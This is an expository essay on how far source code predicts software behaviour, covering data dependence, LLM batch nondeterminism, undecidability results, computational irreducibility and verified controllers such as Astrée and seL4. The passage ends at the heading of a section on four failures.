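# How far readable source code predicts the behaviour of large data-driven software

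## What does it mean for source code to settle what a program does?

Source code is the human-readable text of a program, written in a language such as C or Python. A compiler or interpreter turns it into instructions, and the machine carries out only those instructions. For some programs, someone who reads the source code carefully enough can therefore say what the program will do. This is mostly not possible for a search engine, a social media feed or a shop that sets its prices by computer, even if the code is short, public and well written. The output of such software also depends on stored records, settings that operators change, and numbers that another program has computed from data, none of which are in the source code.

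*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, published by the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare in 1969, is a classic statement of the optimistic view. Hoare called programming an exact science because, in his view, every consequence of running a program "in any given environment" can "in principle" be found by pure deduction from its text. Both conditions are easy to meet for the programs he was writing about, which were small and did arithmetic on whole numbers. For a search engine, someone would first have to specify the environment, and the deduction could still take too long to carry out.

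### What goes into an output

It helps to write a program's output as a function of everything that affects it:

y = P(x, D, c, w, r)

The source code gives only P. The input x is the request, such as a search query or a sensor reading. D is the stored data that the program consults when it answers, such as records of links, clicks or purchases, and it can be very large. Google's search index covered hundreds of billions of web pages and took up more than 10^17 bytes in April 2019, according to *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 2021). The configuration c is the set of named values that operators set outside the code, such as weights, thresholds and on/off switches. The learned weights w are numbers that a training program computes from data and that then determine outputs. The randomness r is usually a stream of numbers that a generator computes from a starting value,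 the seed.

The boundaries between P, c and w are partly a matter of convention. A threshold that a programmer types into the code belongs to P, but if she moves it to a settings file it belongs to c, and the program behaves exactly as before. Lampson, a veteran designer of computer systems, separates mechanism (what a system can do) from policy (what it should do). He observes that administrators rather than engineers set the policy, which typically changes much faster than the code. This separation is good engineering, but it makes the code less informative to readers, because the more adaptable designers make a system, the more of its behaviour they move from P into c. Machine learning moves still more behaviour out of P. Lampson treats it as a way of producing programs, in which the program is a neural network and learning adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the training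 data. On that description, w is most of the program, and the code that a person can read is the machinery around it.

A program's behaviour can depend even on the machine that runs it. Hoare gives the example of a toy computer whose largest whole number is 3. Depending on the hardware's convention, 3 + 1 has no result, gives 3, or gives 0, although the program text is the same in all three cases. Facts about the hardware can count as configuration here.

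With the formula in place, one can say exactly what the code leaves open. Let K be the set of all combinations of D, c, w and r that a reader thinks possible. The underdetermination at request x is then the set of outputs the program can give as those combinations vary:

U(x) = { P(x, D, c, w, r) : (D, c, w, r) in K }

If U(x) has one member, the code settles the output for that request. If it has more than one, the size of the gap in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of members, which is roughly how many yes-or-no answers the reader would need to identify the actual output.

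K is a property of the reader, not the program. An engineer with access to the live database has a narrow K and an outsider has a wide one, so the same line of code can settle an output for the engineer but leave it open for the outsider. The definition takes the reader's knowledge into account because people use what they know to make predictions. In this sense, a program is predictable from code when a reader can say what it will output without running it on the live data.

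### Two programs of three lines

Consider a thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees, off above 21, and otherwise leaves it alone:

```
if temperature < 19: heating = on
if temperature > 21: heating = off
set the heating switch to heating
```

And consider a news site whose front page shows the five most-read of its 1,000 articles:

```
counts = number of times people have read each article
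ranked = articles sorted by counts, highest first
show the first five articles in ranked
```

A thermostat program that takes at most a minute to read has two possible outputs, heating on and heating off. At 17 degrees the heating is on and at 23 it is off, whatever happened earlier. At 20 degrees the output depends on whether the heating was already on, so the program stores one bit of data, and the code leaves at most one bit undetermined. Someone who remembers whether the room was last too cold or too warm can work out whether the heating is on.

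On the news page, the request carries no information beyond "show me the page", so all differences between outputs come from D. There are 1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996, or about 9.9 × 10^14, ordered lists of five different articles, so specifying one takes about 50 bits. The code rules out none of them, since for any list, some set of read counts would put those five articles on top in that order. If the site grows to 100,000 articles, the number of bits rises to about 83, while the code stays the same.

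Fifty bits is an upper limit, because it is calculated for a reader who regards every list as possible. Someone who saw the page an hour ago, or who knows the day's main story, would dismiss nearly all of the lists as far-fetched, but they would be predicting mostly from knowledge of the news rather than from the code.

Even the thermostat's code does not let a reader predict when the heating will come on next Tuesday, because that depends on the weather and on who leaves a window open. It does give her a complete table from circumstances to outputs, short enough that she can write it down and check any row against the dial on the wall. The news page's code gives her an equally complete rule, but its inputs are a thousand numbers that sit in a company's database and change with every click. The difference lies in these inputs, since the two programs are alike in length, clarity and the skill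 needed to read them.

### Determinism and prediction

A program is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever every input, record, setting and random seed is the same. Both toy programs are deterministic in this sense. Determinism is different from predictability, though people often confuse the two. The physicist Jean Bricmont, in *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?*, illustrates the difference with a clock in a locked drawer. Nobody can see its hands, so nobody can say what time it shows, but it would be odd to claim that the clock has stopped obeying deterministic laws. In his account, determinism concerns how nature behaves, while predictability depends on what people can observe, analyse and compute. Likewise, someone who cannot see the read counts cannot predict what the news page will show, even though the program is deterministic.

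Bricmont also gives an example that works as a one-line program. It takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by ten, drops the whole-number part, and repeats, so 0.7341... becomes 0.341..., then 0.41..., and so on. The process is completely deterministic, but each step removes one decimal place of the starting number, so a person who knows that number to only six places knows nothing about the result after six steps. The code only shifts digits that were already in the data.

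*Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) argues that the philosopher Karl Popper confused determinism with predictability when he defined scientific determinism as the doctrine that one can predict the future state of any closed physical system. A similar distinction appears in measurements of real computers. In *Determinism, Complexity, and Predictability in Computer Performance*, Garland, James and Bradley (2013) start from the premise that computers are deterministic and ask why forecasts of their behaviour sometimes fail. They report that the processor and memory loads of some simple programs are easy to forecast, while those of gcc, a widely used compiler, are not. They conjecture that complexity can in practice overwhelm a deterministic forecasting model. Because they used past measurements to forecast how hard a machine is working, not what a program outputs, their results support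 the general distinction more than any claim about reading code.

Whether software counts as deterministic depends on what one includes among its inputs. Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, makes the general point that determinism is a property of models rather than of physical systems, and that it depends on how one defines a model's inputs and behaviour. Large language models are an example. Such a model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and operators can set it always to take the token with the highest score, which removes r from the formula. Even then, the same prompt may not produce the same text every time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of numbers. The order matters because computers round as they add. On a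 machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 if one adds from left to right, and 101 if one adds the small numbers first. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, such a rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the text can differ from there.

The effect is real, but there is less evidence about how often it occurs. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of one prompt in five batch settings. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output diverged from that of the prompt run alone at token 58, while the outputs from the other three batches matched it exactly. The test shows that outputs can diverge, but it doesn't measure how often. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, and found that accuracy and answer length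 varied among them even when the model always chose the highest-scoring token. It recommends 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds less coarsely, for reproducible results.

Someone who defines the input x as the prompt alone will call such a system nondeterministic. If x also includes the hardware and the rest of the batch, this source of variation becomes deterministic. The second description is more accurate, but it doesn't help the user predict the output, because the rest of the batch can consist of other people's requests. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that a person who sends the same prompt twice may get two different answers only because the server grouped it with different requests.

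### Readable code and known behaviour

The news page shows that readable code can have unknown output, but it is also possible to know everything a program does when its code is unreadable. Suppose the thermostat's program were ten thousand lines of tangled code that nobody could follow. If it takes readings from −40 to 60 degrees in steps of a tenth, and remembers only whether the heating is on, there are 1,001 possible readings and two remembered states. A tester can learn the program's complete behaviour by running all 2,002 cases in an afternoon.

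*The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that people can always understand a technology at a higher level, through its design and operational goals and its inputs and outputs, and that systems become black boxes because of traditional power structures. Someone who knows that a front page exists to show popular articles does understand something important about it, and the read counts are secret because the company chose to keep them secret. But knowing the page's purpose is not enough to predict its five headlines, and studying its inputs and outputs means watching the program run, not reading its code. Kroll's claim and the claim that the code leaves 50 bits open are both true of this page, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from different uses of the word "understand".

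### Exact outputs and properties

A reader who cannot name the five headlines can still be certain that they will belong to five different articles, provided the site has at least five articles and lists none of them twice. All 9.9 × 10^14 possible lists have that property. By the definition above, a reader can predict a property whenever every member of U(x) has it, however large U(x) is. An invariant is a statement about a program's behaviour that holds for every possible input and all possible data.

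Hoare had this kind of prediction in mind. He says that assertions about a program's results will usually state general properties of the variables' values and the relationships between them, rather than a particular value for each variable. His example is a program that divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y, counting the subtractions in q and keeping what is left in r. (These letters are Hoare's and are unrelated to the formula for outputs.) He proves that when the program finishes, x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. A reader can rely on this without knowing what x and y will be. Hoare notes that the proof holds only if the program finishes. If y is zero, it never does, because it keeps subtracting zero.

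Some properties are much more useful than others. "Five different articles" would also be true of a page that showed the five oldest. A stronger invariant of the same three lines is that no article off the page has more reads than an article on it. This relates the output to the data, so an auditor with access to the read counts could use it to detect a tampered page. An author still could not use it to predict whether her article will be on the front page tonight.

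Asking for properties is also easier when somebody has written down which ones the program should have. Lampson divides software into precise and approximate. Precise software has a specification, a statement of what the program must do, and customers are unhappy if the program breaks it. His examples include aircraft and nuclear reactor control, spreadsheets and word processors. Approximate software, such as web search, online shopping, face recognition and social media, has a very loose specification or none. A spreadsheet's output depends entirely on what people type into it, but its makers still promise that it will evaluate the formulas correctly, so the division is not simply between programs that use little data and those that use a lot. With a social media feed, a reader who gives up on exact outputs and turns to properties may find that nobody has said which properties it should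 have.

### Two obstacles

Bricmont notes that to predict a system's behaviour, one has to measure its present state precisely enough and compute its later states with the formula that governs how it changes. Either step can fail without the other failing, and in software the two failures have different remedies.

One obstacle is missing information, when the reader has P but lacks some of D, c, w and r. The other is computation that cannot be shortened, when the reader has all five but can get the output only by carrying out the program's steps or having a machine do so. We can tell which obstacle is present by supposing that the reader has a full copy of everything the program uses. On the news page, the difficulty would then disappear, since anyone with patience can pick the five largest of a thousand numbers.

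In the Game of Life, a full copy gives the reader nothing new, because the reader has everything at the start. The game consists of a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and a fixed rule that computes every cell's next state from the number of its living neighbours. Some starting patterns are easy to predict. A small pattern called the glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after a million steps it will have moved 250,000 cells. For other patterns, nobody has a general method that is better than working through the steps. Bricmont mentions the Game of Life and Turing machines (idealised computers) as deterministic systems that are more unpredictable, in a precise technical sense, than the usual chaotic ones. This unpredictability is related to theorems showing that no general procedure can answer certain questions about programs, even given all the data.

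Publishing the data supplies the missing information but does not reduce the amount of computation. Neither is a serious obstacle for the thermostat, or for many larger controllers that read a few sensors in a fixed cycle and set a few actuators by fully specified rules. Both are obstacles for a human reader of large data-driven software, who could not do by hand the arithmetic behind a single page of search results. But a search engine has to answer within a second or so because people are waiting, so another set of machines with the same data, configuration, weights and seed could reproduce the answer about as quickly. For an outsider who wants to predict one particular output, the missing information is therefore usually the main obstacle.

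## What can no reader of code predict, even with all the data?

A reader who has a program's source code and every record, setting, learned weight and random seed it uses can get any particular output by running the program. But a run doesn't reveal whether the program will ever finish, or whether it behaves correctly on all possible inputs, and logicians have proved that no general method can answer either question. The reader may also want a shortcut that gives an output sooner than the program can produce it. There is a precise definition of a program with no such shortcut, but it is much harder to show that a given program meets it.

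### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. Running the program answers the question only if it stops, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

Alan Turing proved in 1936, in slightly different terms, that no program can decide this correctly in every case. Suppose somebody has written a program halts(p, x) that takes the text of a program p and an input x, and always returns the right answer, yes or no. Then anyone could write this:

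```
flip(p):
    if halts(p, p) = yes: loop forever
    otherwise: stop
```

If a program called halts could always tell whether a given program stops on a given input, another program, flip, could use it to check whether a program stops when given its own text as input. If halts returns yes, flip loops for ever, and if it returns no, flip stops. When flip is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what halts predicted. So a correct halts cannot exist, even though flip's code and input are both fully known.

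### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to behavioural properties, which depend only on what a program outputs for each input, including whether it outputs anything at all. "Doubles every number" is a behavioural property, whereas "contains the word *if*" is a property of the text that a text search can check. By Rice's theorem, no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have it or none do.

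The proof shows that any such method would solve the halting problem. Suppose that a checker could always tell whether a program doubles every number. To find out whether program p halts on input x, someone could write a new program t that takes a number n, runs p on x, discards the result, and then returns 2n. This program doubles every number if p halts on x, and never returns anything if p runs for ever. The checker's result for t would therefore show whether p halts on x, without anyone running t. Since no program can solve the halting problem, the checker cannot exist.

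*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that the same construction works for other properties. The proof replaces "return 2n" with any program that has the property. If a program that never outputs anything already has the property, the proof instead uses a program that lacks it and reverses the verdict.

Researchers disagree about how far Rice's theorem reaches. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) treats an AI model as equivalent to a Turing machine and uses the theorem to argue that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model's outputs satisfy a given test. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that the theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, so deciding this may be possible. Both arguments are about arbitrary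 machines and do not address what can be proved about one particular machine.

### Proofs about particular programs

Turing and Rice showed that no single method can be right about every program. People can still prove things about individual programs, and they can write methods that sometimes return "don't know".

The largest demonstration of this involves very small programs. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an endless tape of cells and a table of instructions. For each internal state and each symbol on the tape, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. With five states and two symbols, the table has only ten entries, and a tape that starts blank holds no data. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, reduced about 16.7 trillion such machines to 181,385,789 that needed analysis, and determined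 whether each one halts. The slowest halting machine takes 47,176,870 steps. Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, verified the whole argument.

The collaborators did most of this with deciders. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes a decider as a program that takes a machine and outputs HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. Each decider recognises one type of endless behaviour, and where one outputs UNKNOWN, the next can take over. Most of the deciders in the final proof look for a set of configurations (tape, position and state) that includes the machine's starting configuration but no halting configuration, and that no step leads out of. If such a set exists, the machine never halts. The set can include many configurations the machine never visits, so nobody has to know exactly what the machine does. Static analysis of flight software relies on similar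 overestimates.

All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, and each of these needed its own proof. One of them enters its endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have discovered the loop by running the machine.

Proving what a single program will do can be as hard as any problem in mathematics. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. They also cite a 744-state machine that encodes the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the hypothesis for the proof checker Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of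 the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check that found no errors. If the encoding is right, the 744-state machine never halts, but nobody could say so with certainty until that month, even though its table of rules had been available for years.

Even with all the code and data, a reader may be unable to prove whether a program ever halts using the standard axioms of mathematics. For example, a 748-state Turing machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of such axioms. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but proving that it never halts requires assumptions beyond ZF.

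### Finite memory

Unlike Turing's machines, which have unlimited tape, real computers have finite memory. A deterministic program with a fixed amount of memory and no new input must either halt or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. One can therefore decide whether it halts by running it for as many steps as it has possible states, because a program still running after that many steps will never halt.

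Checking every state is practical only when a program has little memory. Twenty bits give 2^20 = 1,048,576 states, which a computer that checks a million a second gets through in about a second. If the program also reads a 10-bit sensor in every cycle, there are 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, combinations of state and reading, which take about 18 minutes to check. One gigabyte is 8 billion bits, which give 2^8,000,000,000 states. That number has about 2.4 billion digits, and no computer will ever check them all. The halting problem is solvable in principle for a web server because its memory is finite, but in practice it has too many states to check.

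A proof can still cover a huge number of states at once. Hoare, for example, proved a result about division by repeated subtraction without trying any of the numbers it covers.

### Programs without shortcuts

Even a program that is certain to finish can be hard to predict if the only way to learn its result is to go through its steps. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called this computational irreducibility and conjectured that it is common.

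His standard examples are rows of black and white cells, in which each new row follows from the one above. The colour of a new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. These three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so a rule is a list of eight colours, one for each case, and there are 2^8 = 256 rules. If the first row has one black cell, that cell can affect up to 2n + 1 cells in row n. Reaching row 1,000 by computing every row in turn takes about a million cell updates.

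Some rules have a shortcut that gives any row without working out the rows before it. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give the example of rule 158. If 1 stands for black, every even-numbered row consists of the block 1110, repeated, with a final 1. Row 1,000 is therefore 500 copies of 1110 and a 1. They could not find such a formula for rule 30, whose list of answers is just as short.

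It is surprisingly difficult to define the absence of a shortcut. One might require every program that computes row n to go through all the earlier rows, but a program could go through slightly disguised versions of the rows and remove the disguise at the end. Zwirn and Delahaye's definition allows for disguises that are cheap to remove. Let f(n) be the state after n steps. A simulation is a program that works out f(1), f(2) and so on in order until it reaches f(n), and T(n) is the time that the most efficient simulation takes. Then f is computationally irreducible if every program that computes f(n) for all n also produces, in order, data r(1), r(2) and so on, from which one fixed program can recover f(1), f(2) and so on. Recovering f(n) from r(n) must take a number of steps F(n) such that

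F(n) / (T(n)/n) → 0 as n grows

Since T(n)/n is the simulation's average time per step, removing the disguise has to cost much less than simulating one step.

They then prove that no program can compute an irreducible f(n) for every n faster than the simulation, apart from a constant factor. They extend any program that computes f(n) so that it also recovers f(i) as soon as it has produced r(i). Together, these recoveries add only a vanishing fraction of T(n). The extended program goes through every state in order, so it is a simulation and needs time of order T(n), which means the original program must too. The result applies only to programs that work for every n, because for a single n the fastest program just prints a stored answer.

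Zwirn and Delahaye leave open the problem of proving that any explicit example meets the definition. Their candidates include Rule 30 and the nth prime number. They do prove that a universal machine, which can run any program given to it, cannot be sped up by more than a factor of about the square of the logarithm of n. A larger speed-up would apply to every program the machine runs, including some for tasks that provably cannot be done that fast. So no general method can predict programs much faster than running them, although many individual programs have shortcuts.

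### Trying to outrun small machines

Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, tested how often they could predict a machine's results without running it to the end. They ran all 2,985,984 three-state machines of one type on the inputs 0 to 20, stopping each run after 1,000 steps. Where a machine had not finished, a program that looks for formulas in number sequences tried to fill the gap from the machine's other results. Given 3, 6, 9, 12, a gap and 18, for example, it fills in 15. The program succeeded only if it got the output, running time and memory use right for all 21 inputs.

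They tested 1,684 machines in this way, counting each mirror-image pair once. In the first round, the predictor was wrong about 45 and missed values for another 108. After they improved it and let the machines run for up to two million steps, it found formulas for all but eight machines, just under half a percent of the total. The slowest of the eight needed 894,481,409 steps. In a sample of 30,955 four-state machines, the predictor failed on 69 in the first round. For one of these, it gave a plausible running time of 45,925 steps, but the machine actually took 43,739.

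Most of these machines were thus easy to predict faster than by running them, but they are tiny, so the percentages don't carry over to ordinary software. The predictor's failures also don't show that no shortcut exists. It found no formula for one of the eight unsolved output sequences, which begins 21, 43, 1367, 2735, 1398111, 2796223, even though every second number in it is twice the previous one plus 1.

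### Forecasting a deterministic machine

Garland and colleagues also extrapolated from past behaviour, but on real computers. Two of their four programs were simple loops that repeatedly fill a table of numbers, one row by row and the other column by column. The others were the compiler gcc and the speech recogniser sphinx3. The team measured how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory (cache misses) and how many instructions it completed per clock cycle. They held back the last 4,000 measurements in each record and forecast them by finding the earlier stretch most like the current one and assuming that what followed would be the same.

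To measure how complex a record is, they used permutation entropy. One slides a window of n successive measurements along the record and notes only the order of their sizes. The values 9, 1, 7 give the pattern 231, because the second is the smallest, the third comes next and the first is the largest. If p(π) is the share of windows with pattern π, the permutation entropy is

H = −Σ p(π) log₂ p(π)

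Dividing the permutation entropy by log₂(n!), its largest possible value, puts it on a scale from 0, when the same pattern always occurs, to 1, when all patterns are equally common. The forecast errors below are fractions of the range between the lowest and highest measurement.

| Program | Error, cache misses | Permutation entropy, cache misses (n = 6) | Error, instructions per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
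| Column-by-column loop | 0.008 | 0.40 | 0.016 |
| Row-by-row loop | 0.032 | 0.45 | 0.078 |
| gcc | 0.142 | 0.98 | 0.203 |
| sphinx3 | 0.203 | 0.98 | 0.367 |

Garland and colleagues suggest that records with a permutation entropy below about 0.7 are highly predictable, and that above about 0.97 complexity may hide the underlying determinism. For cache misses, the measure separates the loops from the large programs and ranks the two loops correctly, but it ranks the two large programs incorrectly, because gcc has slightly higher entropy than sphinx3 but a smaller error. The comparison covers only four programs, and the loops ran on a different type of processor from the large programs, which may account for part of the gap between them.

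The column-by-column loop is three lines of C. Its cache misses are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the machine's state grow quickly, yet they were the easiest to forecast. A reader of those three lines could say exactly which numbers end up in the table but would learn very little about the cache misses, which also depend on the processor.

### Certain properties, unknown outputs

*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) objects that computational irreducibility is a misleading idea, because unpredictability depends on the level of description. Nobody can follow every molecule of air in a room, but a simple law relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature. *Governing the Rule Space* (2026) makes the point more cautiously, citing work by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld on rows of cells like Wolfram's. Some of these are irreducible in detail but predictable when one groups cells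 and ignores the differences within a group. This is a good reason not to treat irreducible systems as wholly unpredictable, but it does not provide a shortcut to the exact state of each cell.

In software, the predictable part is often a property that the programmers built in. Consider a chess program:

```
moves = all legal moves in this position
score each move by searching six turns ahead
play the move with the highest score
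```

A chess program's developers can guarantee that it will never make an illegal move. It always chooses from a list of legal moves, however it scores them, so the developers only have to prove that the list is correct. They can also expect it to beat most opponents, but their evidence is a record of test games rather than a proof. They cannot say which move it will play in an unfamiliar position. To predict its moves as quickly as it finds them, they would have to be able to play as well as it does. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, looking six turns ahead means considering 30^6, or 729 million, sequences of moves. Good programs skip most of these, but far too many remain for a person to check.

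A chess player can see the whole position and lacks only the time to calculate. Someone reading a search engine's code lacks the data instead. A simple ranking program that sorts a finite list of pages by score can be proved to finish, and anyone with all the data could run it. A reader with an impossible machine that solves the halting problem and completes any calculation instantly could settle Goldbach's conjecture. She still could not name the top search result from the ranking code alone, because it depends on links and clicks she has never seen.

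## Why can a controller's behaviour be worked out from its code?

Controllers are programs that set actuators such as motors, valves or lamps. Engineers write them under tight restrictions, largely so that they can show what a program will do before anyone depends on it. They can choose to write only programs that are easy to prove things about, even though Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding how any given program will behave.

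### The fixed cycle

Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, describe a family of control programs of up to 132,000 lines of C, all with the same form:

```
set the starting values
loop forever:
    read the sensors
    compute the outputs and the new stored values
    write the outputs to the actuators
    wait for the next clock tick
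```

These programs never request more memory while they run, so a reader can list all their variables. The engineers also state in advance the range of values each sensor can deliver. In the formula y = P(x, D, c, w, r), the settings c are constants in the code, w and r are absent, and D contains only values the program stored in earlier cycles. Anyone who knows the starting values and every sensor reading since can work out D from the code, unlike on the news page, where D came from the public.

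The stored data is bounded but can be large. The 132,000-line program has about 10,000 variables that keep their values from one cycle to the next.

Some programming languages build the cycle in. Halbwachs, Caspi and colleagues, in *The Synchronous Data Flow Programming Language LUSTRE*, present a language for control and monitoring systems in which a program is a set of equations that hold at every clock tick. For example,

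count = 0 -> pre(count) + 1

means that count is 0 at the first tick and afterwards one more than it was at the previous tick. A program remembers values through operators such as pre, so a reader can find what it stores by looking for them. According to Verimag's *The Synchronous Language Lustre*, a page by the laboratory that created it, the language moved into industry in 1993 and is now the core of SCADE, a tool that Airbus and others use. Engineers can draw a controller as a diagram in SCADE, which then generates the C code. Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet, in *Scade 6*, call the code generator a key addition to Lustre, because it meets the strictest safety standards.

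### Finishing in time

Lustre treats each cycle's computation as if it took no time. This simplification is harmless as long as the work always finishes before the next cycle starts. Engineers therefore need the program's worst-case execution time, the longest that a piece of code can take on a given processor, whatever its inputs and stored values.

An engineer only needs an upper limit on a controller's running time, not the exact time, and can calculate that limit from the code. For steps in sequence, the engineer adds their limits. For an if-statement, the engineer uses the slower branch, and for a loop, multiplies the time of the longest pass by the largest number of passes. This is why controllers need loops of limited length. For example, if a program reads eight sensors at up to 40 microseconds each, follows a branch that takes either 200 or 500 microseconds, and spends up to 100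 microseconds on its outputs, the limit is 320 + 500 + 100 = 920 microseconds, which fits within a 10-millisecond cycle.

Adding up the time each step takes is harder on real processors, because a step takes longer when its data is missing from fast memory. Garland and colleagues found these cache misses hard to predict in large programs, but a timing analyser can assume a miss wherever it cannot rule one out. *Probabilistic Interval Analysis of Unreliable Programs* (2024) names aiT as an analyser of this type. AbsInt, which makes aiT, applies it to the compiled program rather than the C code, because the processor runs the compiled instructions.

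### A crossing, worked in full

One example is a program that controls a pedestrian crossing with a push button. It stores the colour of the road light (green, amber or red), the colour of the pedestrian light (green or red), and whether somebody has called for a crossing. At the start, the road light is green, the pedestrian light is red and nobody has called for a crossing.

```
every 5 seconds:
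    if the button was pressed since last time: called = yes
    if road = green and called = yes:        road = amber
    else if road = amber:                    road = red
    else if ped = green:                     ped = red
    else if road = red and called = yes:     ped = green, called = no
    else if road = red:                      road = green
    set the lights to road and ped
```

The variables allow 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, and in two of them both sides have green. To find which combinations can occur, a reader can start from the initial state and work out which state the rules lead to after a cycle without a press and after a cycle with one. The reader then does the same for each new state until no new ones appear.

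| State | Road | Pedestrians | Called | Next, no press | Next, press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | green | red | no | A | B |
| B | amber | red | yes | C | C |
| C | red | red | yes | D | D |
| D | red | green | no | E | C |
| E | red | red | no | A | D |

All ten transitions lead back to the five states in the table, so the program never leaves them, however people use the button. None of these states gives both sides green, and this completes the proof that the program never does. The proof has the same form as those that settled most of the Busy Beaver machines.

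The table also shows a fault. If somebody presses the button during every pedestrian green, the program alternates between D and C, and the cars wait forever. The proof is still correct, because it only ruled out both sides having green together. One fix is to register presses only while the road has green. D then always leads to E and E to A, so the road gets green in at least one cycle out of every five.

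### Model checking

A model checker is a program that automates this enumeration. It follows every transition from the starting state until it finds a state that violates the required property or has no new states left to check. If it finds a violation, it also outputs the steps that lead there, so engineers can see what to repair.

In 1997 researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center applied the model checker SPIN to part of the Remote Agent, an experimental program for controlling the spacecraft Deep Space 1. They rewrote that part by hand in SPIN's input language and found five errors in the way its simultaneous tasks interacted. In May 1999, with the spacecraft in flight, the program got stuck because of a similar error in a part they had not checked.

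Model checking is difficult when a program has many possible states, and even a hundred yes-or-no variables allow about 1.3 × 10^30 combinations. Modern model checkers can sometimes handle that many by describing whole sets of states compactly, but Blanchet and colleagues judged the method unsuitable for their C programs. They expected that a faithful model could take longer to write than the program, and that someone writing it by hand could easily leave out the errors the check was meant to find.

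### Abstract interpretation

Their alternative was abstract interpretation, which replaces exact states with an overestimate that is easier to compute. In the simplest version, an analyser keeps only a range for each variable. Take this loop:

```
x = 0
loop forever:
    read s, which is between 0 and 100
    x = x/2 + s
```

The largest possible x is 100 after one cycle, then 150, then 175, and so on without end. The analyser therefore tries a wider range from a prepared list, say 0 to 1,000, instead of following every cycle. If x is in that range before a cycle, it is between 0 and 600 afterwards. The starting value is also in the range, so x can never leave it. The analyser can then lower the upper limit by repeating the calculation from 600, which gives 400, and then 300. If x is stored in a variable that holds numbers up to 32,767, it cannot overflow.

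Overestimates can also cause false alarms. Suppose a program copies x, which is between 0 and 100, into y and then divides by y − x + 1. The divisor is always 1, but an analyser that tracks only each variable's range calculates that y − x could be −1 and reports a possible division by zero. To remove such alarms, Blanchet and colleagues made their analyser, Astrée, also track limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables.

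Astrée's developers developed it on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so that they could treat every alarm as false until shown otherwise. On the 132,000-line program, they reduced the false alarms from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 on some versions. The analysis took 1 hour 40 minutes on an ordinary PC. The facts Astrée established about the main loop fill more than 4.5 megabytes of text, so although these predictions come from the code, no human reader could have made them unaided.

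Later versions of Astrée did better on larger programs. *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer* reports analysing 380,000 lines of flight-control code in 10.5 hours with no false alarms. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) also reports no false alarms for Airbus control software of up to a million lines.

Astrée proves only that no sequence of inputs can cause a run-time error, such as an overflow, a division by zero or a read beyond the end of a table. It does not prove that the aircraft climbs when the pilot pulls the stick. The proof also depends on the engineers' figures for the ranges of the sensor inputs and the longest time the program will run without a restart. The running time is needed because some programs count events, and a counter that only goes up will eventually overflow.

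### A proof of everything the code does

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved much more about a smaller program, the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system, and it shares out memory and processor time among other programs. seL4 has a small interface and strict limits on what it stores, though it is not a controller.

A specification defines what every request to the kernel should do, and a machine-checked proof shows that the C code always follows it. The proof pairs states of the code with states of the specification. Whenever a paired code state s can lead to s′, the specification must allow a step from the partner of s to some partner of s′. If this holds for every step, the code can never do anything that the specification forbids. Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, for example that every link in a list has a correct link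 back.

The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and took 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof has 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, roughly 9 of which went into tools and methods that other projects can reuse. It holds however the programs running on the kernel behave, even if they are malicious. Klein and colleagues concede that the specification may describe something users don't want. The specification is about a third as long as the code when both are in the same notation, so it is at least easier to check than the code.

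In 2009 the seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, about 600 lines of assembly code and the hardware were correct. The project's current list of assumptions, *What the Proofs Assume*, still includes the hardware, but it no longer includes the compiler for some processors because a tool now verifies the compiler's output. According to the list, the proof's predictions do not apply if a cosmic ray changes the memory.

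### Four failures

A proof of this type shows how the program behaves if certain assumptions hold. In four well-known accidents and incidents, engineers could read the code, but a faulty assumption about its surroundings caused the problem.

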